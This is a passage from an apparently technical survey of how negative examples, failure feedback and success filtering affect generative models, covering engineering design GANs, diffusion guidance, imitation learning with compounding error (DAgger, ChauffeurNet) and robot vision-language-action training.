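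Most of the gain came suddenly. For Mistral-7B on ARC, going from 64 to 128 negative examples added nearly 15 percentage points with only eight more weight updates. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few dozen wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so it must already have known the science but lacked a way to tell true answers from plausible ones.

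Having twice as many examples and adapters doesn't explain the combined system's result. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive adapter with the original model, so that all the new training examples were wrong answers, the learning curve was much the same. When they varied the negative adapter's weight, accuracy peaked at 0.9 to 1.0 times the positive adapter's weight.

The positive adapter slightly lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong options on test questions. In the first step of the 100-candidate example, by contrast, the near miss became almost four times as probable. The pretrained model presumably favoured on-topic answers already, so its training looked more like the later steps, in which the near miss slowly becomes less probable. The negative adapter made wrong options much more likely and irrelevant ones somewhat more likely. It also made correct answers less likely,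 though its training included none.

Another possible explanation for these gains is that the negative adapter learned how wrong options are usually phrased rather than which statements are false. People who write tests have habits in how they word wrong answers. In HellaSwag, a language model wrote the wrong endings, so an adapter could do well there by recognising machine-written text. Learning a simple cue like this could also explain the sudden jump after about a hundred examples.

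One of Hamdan and Yuret's comparisons bears on this, although they ran it for a different purpose. They trained the negative adapter on three kinds of wrong answer to ARC questions:

- near misses, which were wrong options from the same question;
- irrelevant answers, which were wrong options from other ARC questions;
- unrelated answers from other tests, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to the question about compounds.

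The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped. The irrelevant answers came from the same pool of wrong options as the near misses, so their phrasing was the same on average. If phrasing were the whole explanation, the irrelevant answers should have helped as much as the near misses.

Even the unrelated answers brought accuracy to 70%, nearly four points above training on correct answers alone. They contained no science and none of the ARC writers' style, so neither explanation accounts for this part of the gain. An adapter trained on unrelated answers may learn to ignore the question, so subtracting its score would remove the advantage of options that are common phrases. That would leave about 11 of the 15 points to explain.

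The comparison doesn't rule out habits that depend on the question. For example, test writers may often make a wrong option by repeating a word from the question, and the adapter could learn that without learning any science. HellaSwag had no such comparison, so the phrasing explanation remains a serious possibility there. A better test would train the negative adapter on wrong answers from one source and evaluate it on near misses from another, such as the model's own mistakes.

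The method also ranks only the options that someone supplies. Hamdan and Yuret say that generating text with two adapters is difficult, and recommend the method for judging answers. Their results are therefore evidence that negative examples help a model recognise near misses, but it remains open whether a model trained this way would write fewer of them.

### Generating valid engineering designs

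Engineering offers a more direct test, because a program can often check whether a generated design is valid. Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, trained a generator on 30,000 valid ship hulls, and only 6% of its outputs were valid. They attribute this largely to training only on valid designs. Invalid designs tend to lie very close to valid ones, and a generator with limited data spreads some of its probability over the gaps between its examples.

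They used a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into designs, and the discriminator learns to distinguish real training designs from generated ones. Training pushes the generator towards designs that the discriminator classifies as real.

Earlier researchers had added negative examples to GANs by putting invalid designs in the same class as generated ones. Regenwetter and colleagues gave the discriminator three classes instead: valid, invalid and generated. If p_v, p_i and p_g are the densities of the three kinds of design, an ideal discriminator gives a design x the following probability of being valid:

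f_v(x) = p_v(x) / (p_v(x) + p_i(x) + p_g(x)).

The formulas for the other two classes have p_i or p_g in the numerator. Dividing f_v by f_i gives p_v/p_i, which measures how much more typical x is of valid designs than of invalid ones. A discriminator that treats invalid and generated designs as one class never learns this ratio separately.

Negative examples can also make a generator too cautious. It can avoid invalid designs by staying far from the boundary and repeating a few safe ones, which is the conflict between avoiding errors and covering the whole language in a practical form. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore added a diversity term to the generator's loss. For a batch of B designs, they compute a matrix S of the similarities between every pair and add a multiple of

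−(1/B) log det S.

If two designs have similarity s to each other and 1 to themselves, the determinant is 1 − s². The term −½ ln(1 − s²) is then about 0.005 when s is 0.1, and about 1.96 when the designs are almost identical, with s = 0.99.

Regenwetter and colleagues used two artificial two-dimensional problems to find out how many negative examples are needed, with the diversity term turned off. In one, the valid points form six clusters, each with a forbidden zone at its centre. The table gives the percentage of generated points that were invalid.

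| Invalid training points | 1,000 valid points | 4,000 valid points | 16,000 valid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A generator trained on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid points made about a sixth as many errors as one trained on 16,000 valid points. More valid points did not help in this problem, but they helped somewhat in the other, where the valid points are spread evenly around many circular holes. There the error rate fell from 6.0% to 3.2% between 1,000 and 4,000 valid points and then stopped falling, while 4,000 invalid points brought it below 1%. In a further experiment on the holes, Regenwetter and colleagues found that every share of negative examples they tried was better than none, and that 20% negatives gave fewer errors than larger shares.

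In both problems, the forbidden zones are right next to the densest valid regions, where negative examples should help most. Results were more modest on twelve engineering tasks, where the three-class generator, now with the diversity term, produced significantly fewer invalid designs than an ordinary GAN on eight. On bike frames, concrete beams and a three-bar truss, it produced slightly more on average. The older method of lumping invalid and generated designs together was significantly better at avoiding invalid designs on six tasks, though its designs were usually less varied.

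Negative examples made little difference on some tasks, including generating ship hulls. Adding 20,000 invalid hulls to the training data lowered the share of invalid output only from 94.0% to 92.1%.

### How much depends on the type of generator

A *diffusion model*, which starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, did far better than a GAN trained on the same 30,000 valid ship hulls. In *ShipGen*, Bagazinski and Ahmed (2023) describe each hull by 45 numbers and call it valid if its surface has no holes and doesn't intersect itself. Choosing the numbers at random gives a valid hull about 0.7% of the time, and the GAN did no better. The diffusion model produced valid hulls 51.1% of the time.

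Bagazinski and Ahmed also tried a method with no training. They averaged the numbers of two randomly chosen valid hulls, and the result was valid 93.1% of the time. The valid examples must therefore have contained much information about validity that the GANs failed to use. This weakens the hull result as an argument against positive-only training, because much of the failure came from the type of generator. But averaging can't fully replace a generator, since it can only produce designs that lie between existing ones.

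Negative examples still made a large difference to the diffusion model. Bagazinski and Ahmed trained a classifier on the 30,000 valid hulls and 20,000 invalid ones, and used it to guide each step of the diffusion process towards valid hulls. The share of valid hulls rose from 51.1% to 99.5%. Coverage of the dataset's range of hulls fell from 0.98 to 0.93, on a scale where a random sample of the dataset scores 1. With the strongest guidance, every hull was valid, but coverage dropped to about zero because the designs were so alike.

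Regenwetter and colleagues also found that a separate classifier was good at filtering out invalid designs. On the problem with six clusters, an ordinary GAN filtered by a classifier produced 0.05% invalid points, compared with 0.40% for the three-class generator. A diffusion model with a classifier produced 0.02% and also matched the true distribution more closely. The drawback is that the classifier discards so much output. For hulls, they estimate an average of 33 calls to the generator and classifier for each accepted design.

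The way a generator represents its output can make some errors impossible or rare. *EngiBench* (2025), which presents a collection of engineering design tasks, compares generators for airfoils (wing cross-sections). A standard GAN often drew jagged or broken outlines, and 30% of its designs failed in simulation. BézierGAN, which builds outlines from smooth curves, consistently produced designs that the simulator could handle. So did a diffusion model, but its designs were all very similar.

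The strongest evidence that correct examples can be enough comes from *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026). In its tasks, a model must predict a set of yes/no values that together satisfy a logical rule. All the training examples obeyed the rule, and the models were never told what it was. A simple model that predicted each value independently broke the rule in 4% to 10% of cases on tasks with two to four logical clauses per variable. A model that predicted the values one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, broke it in 0% to 1.1%.

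Suppose the rule requires at least one of three values to be "yes", and for some input exactly one is, but the model can't tell which and gives each the same probability. The independent model predicts each value separately, so it gives each a one-third probability of being "yes", answers "no" to all three and breaks the rule. The sequential model can learn from correct examples that the third value is always "yes" when the first two are "no". Language models also predict one token after another, so they should have the same advantage when a rule is simple enough to show up in the data. Buleshnyi and colleagues tested the sequential model only on yes/no values, and it isn't guaranteed to always follow the rule.

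### Finding near misses

A developer who has only correct examples can sometimes make near misses by altering them. Nandwani, Ranjan and colleagues (2022) did this for puzzles such as sudoku in *A Solver-Free Framework for Scalable Learning in Neural ILP Architectures*. Their system learns the rules as a set of linear inequalities, and a solution is wrong if it violates any one of them. They reasoned that randomly chosen wrong grids might teach the system little, because a grid far from correct is easy to exclude. They therefore changed correct solutions in a few places, and also picked wrong grids close to the boundaries the system had learned so far.

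After training on 10,000 puzzles, the system solved every 9 × 9 test puzzle, while a neural network trained on solutions alone solved 91.3%. When the puzzles were given as images of handwritten digits, the figures were 98.3% and 71.1%. The two systems also had different architectures, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of negative examples. Altering correct answers to make negative examples is also safest in domains like sudoku, where almost any small change to a solution makes it wrong. Changing a word in an essay often leaves it just as good.

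The solver's own failures are another source of negative examples. Regenwetter and colleagues compared the two sources on topology optimisation, a task in which a generator decides where to place material in a structure. A design is invalid if some of the material is disconnected from the rest. They made one set of negative examples mostly by adding small floating patches to designs, and another mostly by collecting disconnected designs from an ordinary GAN. That GAN produced invalid designs 32.8% of the time. The three-class generator reduced this to 17.6% with the patched designs and 14.8% with the GAN's own failures. The source mattered more for the older method that groups invalid and generated designs together, which had rates of 28.2% and 15.5% respectively.

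Regenwetter and colleagues had expected this improvement, reasoning that a generator's own failures lie closer to valid designs than artificial negative examples do. But they used about 92,000 of the generator's failures and only 35,000 artificial examples, so part of the improvement may have come from having more examples.

### Yes-or-no feedback during training

More recent work gives the generator feedback on its own attempts while it is still learning. Huan, Lu and Aeron (2026), in *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation*, used *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns to move random noise, step by step, towards realistic data. Their main test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic behaviour in space and time. Every training example obeyed the equation, but only 14.2% of the generated ones did so to within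 the set tolerance of 0.033. The generator had learned what solutions look like, and many of its failures were probably near misses, because the average error was 0.041.

Huan and colleagues then let the generator learn from a program that only answers yes or no. Such an answer gives no direction for improvement, since a tiny change to a sample almost never changes it. They therefore trained a second network on the generator's attempts, labelled with the program's answers, to predict from an unfinished sample whether the finished one would pass. This prediction changes smoothly, so training can use its slope to adjust the generator. The weight λ given to this adjustment depends on the current pass rate P and a target b:

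λ ← max(0, λ + η(b − P)).

While the generator is below its target, λ keeps growing. With a target of 98%, the pass rate rose from 14.2% to 97.7%.

In a harder version of the test, Huan and colleagues degraded the training data so that only 39.5% of it met a somewhat looser tolerance. An ordinary model trained on all of it passed 9.8% of the time. Removing the bad examples before training raised the pass rate to 33.2%, while feedback on the generator's own attempts raised it to 90.5%. The earlier method from *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration* (2025), which also uses only yes-or-no answers, reached 46.3%.

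The feedback worked less well for molecules, where the share of chemically stable ones rose from 32.8% to 48.8% against a target of 60%. The method also needs a generator that already succeeds reasonably often, because otherwise the second network gets too few successes to learn what distinguishes them.

If no program can check the outputs, people can label them. In *Censored Sampling for Topology Design* (2025), people marked generated structures as valid or invalid, and networks trained on these labels then steered a diffusion model. This reduced every type of fault the researchers measured, on load cases not seen in training.

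Feedback matters most when a generator has to go beyond its training data. According to *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (2026), what a generator learns about validity from its examples becomes less reliable where examples are scarce, and the paper uses a checker to extend the generator into those regions. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) reports that such feedback typically made the output of imperfect generators more valid and more varied.

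Most checkers for molecules, however, test only particular properties, such as the bonds between atoms, so a molecule can pass every test and still be invalid. Near misses with a fault that no test covers then count as successes, and training on the checker's answers can make them more probable.

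## Imitators that reach situations no expert shows them

Each action a robot or self-driving car takes changes the situation it faces next, whereas a faulty ship hull has no effect on the next hull a generator designs. A small mistake can therefore take a robot or car that imitates an expert somewhere the expert never went. The demonstrations don't show what to do there, so another mistake becomes more likely, and that mistake can take the imitator even further from what it has seen. Roboticists call this *compounding error*.

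Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. The recordings show how to stay in the middle, but not how to get back from half a metre to the left. The car lacks an example of the right action in an unfamiliar position. An example of a wrong action might help, but so might an example of the right action recorded in that position.

### How fast errors compound

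Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on the damage in 2010. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations that the expert meets. The imitator's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

T²ε.

The bound grows with T² because an imitator has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can ruin up to T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100. The total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out.

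The worst case can occur. An imitator that always errs on the first step but would choose correctly in the other 99 situations has an average error rate of exactly 1% across the expert's 100 situations. If it can never get back to those situations after the first error, it gets all 100 steps wrong.

Mistakes do less harm when they are spread evenly over the task. An imitator that has a 1% chance of leaving the expert's path at each step and never returns spends an average of about 37 steps off the path in a 100-step task. If it returned immediately after each mistake, the average would be 1. The effect of task length is easiest to see at a lower error rate. At 0.1%, an imitator that never returns averages about 5 steps off the path in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task.

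In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train an imitator on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, the best of the imitators has an extra cost of at most about uTε, where T is the length of the task, ε is how often the imitator disagrees with the expert in the situations the imitator itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With ε at 1% and T at 100, the extra cost is at most about u. If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 3, then u is 3 and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If a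 robot can knock a glass off the table, which no expert can repair, u may be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T.

DAgger is still positive-only training, because every example it adds is a correct action. The imitator's mistakes determine which situations the expert gives advice on, but no training step directly lowers the probability of those mistakes. DAgger's main drawback is that it needs an expert who can keep answering questions, including about situations the expert would have avoided.

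Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that plain imitation often avoids the quadratic cost without any of this. Ross and Bagnell's bound treats ε as fixed while T grows. But a longer demonstration also contains more examples, and an imitator that applies the same rule at every step can learn from all of them. With n demonstrations, its error rate per step may then be about C/(nT), where C depends on how many rules the imitator has to choose between. Putting this into the bound gives

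T² × C/(nT) = CT/n,

which grows only in proportion to T.

Their proof of this result compares whole runs. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and training maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a run is about C/n, however long the run is. A departure can lower the imitator's score by at most T. If the score depends only on whether the task succeeds in the end, a departure can lower it by at most 1, and the bound no longer depends on the task's length. Foster and colleagues also proved that asking the expert further questions cannot improve on this in general, although it can for particular kinds of task.

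One condition of the result is that the imitator can represent the expert's rule. If it needs a separate rule for each step, C itself grows with T. An expert who varies at random is also harder to imitate, because the imitator's losses shrink more slowly as it gets more demonstrations. Human drivers and robot operators probably break some of these conditions, since they notice things that the cameras miss and don't always act the same way twice. Researchers therefore have to measure how badly errors compound in practice.

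### ChauffeurNet

The self-driving company Waymo ran an early large-scale test. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 26 million examples from expert drivers, equivalent to 60 days of driving. None of the examples contained a collision. The network received a bird's-eye drawing of the road, the traffic lights, the other vehicles and its own recent path, and it planned where the car should be over the next two seconds.

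Imitation alone was enough for simple situations such as stopping at red lights and following a lane. In harder ones, the car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them. Bansal and colleagues attributed these failures to compounding error and made three changes.

Bansal and colleagues first added *perturbed trajectories*. They took a recorded stretch of driving, moved the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path through the new position to the original destination. These examples show how to recover. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or leave the road, and the researchers deliberately kept those.

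Next came losses that penalise bad outcomes. The network predicts a map B, which gives the probability that the car will cover each pixel of a W × H image at a given moment. Another map, Obj, is 1 wherever there is another road user and 0 elsewhere, and Road is 1 wherever there is road. The collision and off-road losses are

L_collision = (1/WH) Σ_x Σ_y B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

L_road = (1/WH) Σ_x Σ_y B(x, y) · (1 − Road(x, y)).

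Training the network to reduce its penalties lowers the probability of every forbidden position at once. But on ordinary recordings, the network soon learns to plan paths close to the expert's, which never touch anything, and the collision loss falls to almost zero. Perturbed trajectories keep producing collisions, so the loss continues to affect training.

This creates a conflict, because the imitation losses still train the network to copy the perturbed path, even where it runs into a parked car. The last change, *imitation dropout*, addresses this by switching off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, leaving only the other losses.

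Bansal and colleagues compared five versions in simulation, with 20 scenarios for each type of situation.

| Training | Recovered after starting off-centre | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0% | about half the time |
| With perturbed trajectories | 50% | about half the time |
| With the added losses as well | 50% | about half the time |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | 100% | about half the time |
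| The same, with imitation dropout | 100% | 10% |

Training on examples of recovery raised the car's recovery rate from zero to 50% without any penalty losses. Adding those losses made no visible difference until imitation was given less weight. They then raised the recovery rate to 100%, and with imitation dropout they also prevented most collisions with the parked car. In some of the remaining collisions, the car was approaching too fast for any driver to steer round the parked car.

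The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the collision and off-road penalties. They were added along with losses that trained the network to follow the shape of the target path and to predict the road and the movements of other vehicles, and every version with the penalties also used the perturbed trajectories. The version with imitation dropout did slightly worse behind a slow car than the one with imitation at half weight. In two of the 20 scenarios, it tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

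The pure imitator drove far worse than the version with imitation dropout, but its planned positions were closer to the expert's on 10,000 held-out examples of recorded driving. Choosing between the models by this test would have meant choosing the wrong one. In the recordings, the car is always where the expert put it, so the test never includes the situations that follow from the model's own mistakes.

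### Showing recovery and penalising failure in recent robots

Many recent robots use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output short sequences of movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on very large datasets and fine-tune it on successful demonstrations. These models still suffer from compounding error. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of them on 511 successful runs of simulated tasks, each with a hidden difficulty such as a transparent lid on a box. Even on the starting scenes used in training, the models succeeded at the first attempt only 10% and 18% of the time. In the failures that Xie and colleagues inspected, the model first deviated slightly and then failed to recover.

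Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, tested recovery and avoidance separately. They had a model trained on successes attempt tasks in a simulator, and they collected its failures. They then used a motion planner, which computes a path to a goal, to turn some of the failed runs into successful ones. These corrected runs are positive examples that start from the model's own mistakes, much like the ones DAgger collects.

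The uncorrected failures served as negative examples. Zheng and colleagues gave the model two action generators, one trained on successes and the other on failures, which share the part of the model that processes images and language. Each generator works like a diffusion model. If e_s and e_f are their predictions of the noise to remove at one step, the robot uses

e_s − λe_f, where λ = α(1 − cos(e_s, e_f)).

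The cosine is 1 when the two predictions point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The weight λ is therefore zero where successful and failed runs look alike, for instance while the arm is still reaching for an object, and it grows as the predictions diverge. The subtraction here changes what the robot does, whereas Hamdan and Yuret combined their two adapters by a similar subtraction only to rank options that someone else had supplied.

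The table gives success rates in per cent. The last three tasks involved unfamiliar objects or cluttered scenes.

| Task | Successes only | With corrected runs | With failure guidance as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 71.3 | 76.7 | 84.7 |
| Lift a peg upright | 70.7 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| Pull a cube to a target | 60.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| Bowl on plate, spoon on bowl | 38.6 | 45.3 | 56.7 |
| Can and banana on plate | 39.3 | 56.0 | 71.3 |
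| Lift an unfamiliar cylinder | 14.7 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| Stack cubes among clutter | 16.0 | 41.3 | 48.0 |
| Sort unfamiliar fruit | 10.7 | 54.7 | 64.0 |

On the five familiar tasks, the corrected runs added 14 percentage points on average and failure guidance a further 10. On the other three, the corrected runs added 36 points and guidance 8. Learning to recover therefore helped most where the original model was weakest. Some of that gain may come from the extra data, because the 1,000 corrected runs were added to 1,500 successful ones. A fairer test would have compared them with 1,000 more ordinary successes.

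Failure guidance can also help without corrected runs. On the task with the bowl and spoon, guidance alone raised success from 38.6% to 50.7%, while corrected runs alone raised it to 45.3%. The largest effect came from a small test with a real robot arm. Zheng and colleagues tested the same trained model 50 times with guidance and 50 times without it, and it picked up a cube in 92% of attempts with guidance and 50% without. The test covered only one task with five starting positions, and from one of those positions the model never succeeded without guidance.

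Too much guidance lowers performance. Success at stacking cubes fell from 84.7% to 76.0% when Zheng and colleagues raised the guidance scale α from 1 to 5.

Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FIERCE*, isolated the effect of a failure penalty during reinforcement learning. Small models learned to put a peg in a hole and to stack cups, first by imitation and then by practising 300 times on a real arm. A larger model monitored the practice and estimated how far the task had progressed and how likely the proposed movement was to end in failure. Apparent progress does not always lead to success. Pushing a misaligned plug towards its socket looks like progress but may jam it, while pulling back looks like a step backwards but may allow the plug to be realigned.

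The training reward combined the final outcome and the estimated progress, minus a multiple of the estimated failure risk. With this penalty, the models succeeded 91% of the time with the peg and 93% with the cups, compared with 82% and 88% without it. Tan and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences of this size could partly be due to luck.

The penalty also has to be specific to the proposed movement. A robot already in trouble has a high risk of failure whatever it does, and penalizing it for being there may discourage the corrective movement it needs, a danger Tan and colleagues acknowledge. When they retrained the evaluating model without information about the proposed movement, success fell to 78% and 84%, below the results with no penalty. Retraining also changed other parts of that model, so the cause remains uncertain.

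Both remedies helped in these ablations, but not equally. In Zheng and colleagues' eight simulated tasks, corrected runs added 5 to 44 points. Penalising or steering away from failure added 5 to 15 points in those tasks and the two that Tan and colleagues tested. The larger effect in the cube trial suggests that avoidance can sometimes matter more, but one task can't show when.

### Finding where a run went wrong

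A failed run usually contains many good movements before the one that ruined it. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, tried to penalise only the part that failed. They built a simulated copy of each real task and divided the task into stages. For picking up a block and placing it on a coaster, the stages are reaching, grasping, carrying and placing, which earn 10%, 25%, 20% and 45% of the credit respectively.

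In a failed run, the stage where the robot got stuck receives a reward of 0, and each stage it completed receives the run's total credit c. The training label is y = 2r − 1, where r is the reward. Positive labels move the model towards the actions it took, and negative labels move it away from them. If the robot fails halfway through placing, c is 0.55 + 0.225 = 0.775, so the completed stages each get a label of +0.55 and placing gets −1.

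But if it fails halfway through grasping, c is only 0.10 + 0.125 = 0.225, so even the completed reach gets a label of −0.55. The method is therefore less selective when a run fails early, although a good reach gets positive labels in later runs that go better.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the labels pointed to the right stage in 192 failed runs. They reset the simulator to various moments in each run and let the model continue from there 16 to 32 times to find when its chance of success fell below one half. The labels identified the correct stage in 78% of the runs, compared with 46% for a simpler signal based on distance to the goal.

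After training, that moment came 31 steps later on average. The chance of success rose by 21 points near that moment, but by only 4 points deep inside the failing stretch. The model had mainly become better at recovering from deviations while they were still small.

On three real tasks under unfamiliar lighting and backgrounds, the method raised success from 41.1% to 72.2%. It started from a version of π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, that had been trained to imitate both real and simulated demonstrations. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 67.8% when trained on only the final outcome and 70.0% when Chen and colleagues added their stage-by-stage signal. The method and outcome-only PPO may be equally good, since with 90 trials each, their 95% confidence intervals were 62% to 80% and 58% to 77%.

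Most of the improvement therefore came from practice with feedback, regardless of the algorithm. Adding demonstrations helped much less. Doubling the real demonstrations from 50 to 100 raised the success rate of plain imitation only from 52.2% to 54.4%. But practice couldn't replace demonstrations. Models that began practising without any had almost no success, and dropping the imitation loss during practice lowered success by 10 to 13 points. Practice rewards a model's successful recoveries and also penalises its failures, so these results don't separate the effects of the two remedies.

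### Labelling failed runs

A simpler way to use failures is to label them and train the model to imitate them too. Xie and colleagues added failed runs to their training data and appended "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to each instruction. At test time they always used the success label. They gave each model the same amount of training and counted how many of 31 new scenes it solved within three attempts.

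| Model and length of training | Successes only | Successes and labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 steps | 5 | 3 |
| π0.5, 50,000 steps | 7 | 2 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 | 1 |

Results also fell on the scenes used in training. The numbers are small, but every comparison of success within three attempts shows the same direction of change. One likely reason is that training on failures left less time for training on successes. Xie and colleagues say their experiment doesn't establish the cause.

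The labels also carried little information, because they gave the outcome of a run but not its cause, which is hidden in these tasks. Xie and colleagues found that general-purpose AI agents controlling the same simulated arm recovered from failures much more often when told the cause. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 why an attempt had failed raised its recovery rate from 43% to 93%.

An earlier experiment found a similar drop in performance. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, collected human-operated runs of two simulated tasks, inserting plugs and packing a drawer. Nearly half of the plug runs had failed. An ordinary model trained without the failures succeeded 47.7% of the time with the plugs and 67.5% with the drawer. A version trained on both successes and failures, with the reward as an extra input, succeeded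 30.0% and 50.8% of the time.

The same failures were also useful for choosing between plans. Park and colleagues built a system in which a planner proposes sequences of subgoals, estimates how likely each sequence is to succeed, and passes the best one to a controller. The controller learned only from successes, so it had no bad movements to imitate. When the planner ranked plans by its own confidence, the system succeeded 50.0% of the time with the plugs and 66.3% with the drawer. When the estimates came from a model trained on failures as well as successes, those rates rose to 61.1% and 75.2%.

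Labels can work better when they describe individual movements. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model that uses such labels. A separate network learns from all the collected runs to estimate how much longer the task will take. The *advantage* of a movement is the time it saves compared with that estimate. Suppose the network estimates that 100 steps remain, and 10 steps later it estimates 85. The robot has saved 5 steps, so the advantage is +5. If the robot has instead dropped the shirt it was folding and the estimate is now 120, the advantage is 100 − 10 − 120 = −30.

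Training places the text "Advantage: positive" before movements whose advantage exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" before the rest. The model learns to imitate all of them, each after its own label, and when the robot works, the model is asked for movements with a positive advantage. Because each movement is labelled separately, a run can supply both good and bad movements whether it succeeds or fails. Amin and colleagues chose this method partly because filtering would have discarded much of the data. Ordinary penalties are also hard to apply to a model that produces movements by flow matching, because it doesn't readily give the probability of a movement.

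The training data also include corrections from people who took over when the robot made a mistake, a form of DAgger that doesn't require asking an expert about every situation. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping. These gains came from the human corrections, the robot's own attempts and the labels together, so they don't show that the labels alone would succeed where Xie and colleagues' labels failed.

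## Keeping only successful attempts, and the wrong steps that slip through

Filtering, which Amin and colleagues decided against, indirectly uses the failures it discards. When a solver filters its own attempts, the training data ends up with many examples of methods that usually work and few of methods that usually fail.

Suppose a solver has two methods for one kind of problem and uses them equally often. Method A succeeds 90% of the time and method B succeeds 10% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, A produces 450 successes and B produces 50. If the solver learns to imitate these successes exactly, it will use A 90% of the time. In the next 1,000 attempts, A produces 810 successes and B produces 10, so A's share of the successes rises to 810/820, or about 99%.

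| | Use of A | Use of B | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After one round | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| After two rounds | 98.8% | 1.2% | 89.0% |

This is the best case for positive-only training. The solver nearly abandons the bad method although no training step ever penalises it.

### What filtering optimises

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what this procedure achieves in general. Let p(a) be the probability that the solver takes action a in some situation, Q(a) the chance that it eventually succeeds after taking a, and V its average chance of success in that situation. By Bayes' rule, the share of action a among the successful attempts is

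p₊(a) = p(a) · Q(a) / V.

Russo proved that a solver with these new probabilities is the exact solution to a *trust-region* problem. Such a problem asks for the largest estimated improvement within a fixed distance of the solver's current behaviour. The limit is there because the estimate comes from old attempts and becomes unreliable if the solver changes too much. In this case the distance is the chi-squared divergence,

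χ² = Σ p(a) · (p₊(a)/p(a) − 1)².

The size of the trust region depends on what Russo calls *action-influence*, the variance of Q/V, and isn't chosen by the developer. Action-influence is large when the solver's choice of action greatly affects its chance of success. In every situation, it exactly equals both the distance moved and the relative improvement from choosing the new action.

The success rates of the two methods above have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the action-influence is (0.4/0.5)² = 0.64. Each method's share changes by 80% of its original value, which gives a distance of 0.8² = 0.64. The success rate rises from 50% to 82%, a relative improvement of 64%. In a task with several steps, the relative improvement is at least as large as the action-influence, because the later choices improve too.

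Exact filtering therefore never lowers the success rate, but it may barely raise it. In an example of Russo's, a solver starts by using two methods equally often, one that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. One round of filtering raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the way to the 50.5% it would reach by always using the better method. The solver needs about 230 rounds before it uses the better method 99% of the time. An algorithm that estimated both success rates from enough data could switch to the better method at once.

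Rare methods also spread slowly. Since Q(a) can't exceed 1, no action's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/V in one round. A solver that already succeeds half the time can at most double its use of a rare method per round, even if that method never fails. It will never learn a method it doesn't try. Russo notes that filtering has no built-in exploration, so progress can stall.

The theorem assumes unlimited attempts, perfect imitation, and a filter that selects for what the developer actually wants. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the last assumption fails. Suppose one action always earns 0.9 points, while another earns 1 point 10% of the time and nothing otherwise. A solver that chooses between them at random averages 0.5 points. If the filter keeps only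 perfect scores, every example it keeps is a lucky gamble, so the solver learns to gamble every time and its average falls to 0.1. A similar mismatch arises when a developer wants sound reasoning but the filter checks only the final answer.

### Filtering compared with methods that penalise failures

There is a theoretical reason to expect filtering to do about as well as methods that also penalise failures. Russo shows that if the solver samples new attempts after every training step, filtering moves its weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Changing the reward for failure to −1 does not change the average direction.

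The softmax update rule shows why. At the start of the two-method example, with a step size of 1, imitating successes changes the logit of A by an average of

0.45 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = +0.2.

The first term comes from A's successes and the second from B's. Penalising failures adds 0.45 × 0.5 from B's failures and subtracts 0.05 × 0.5 from A's, for a net change of another +0.2. On average, the penalties only double the length of the step. Real training samples a few attempts at each problem and takes several steps on each batch, so penalties can have other effects.

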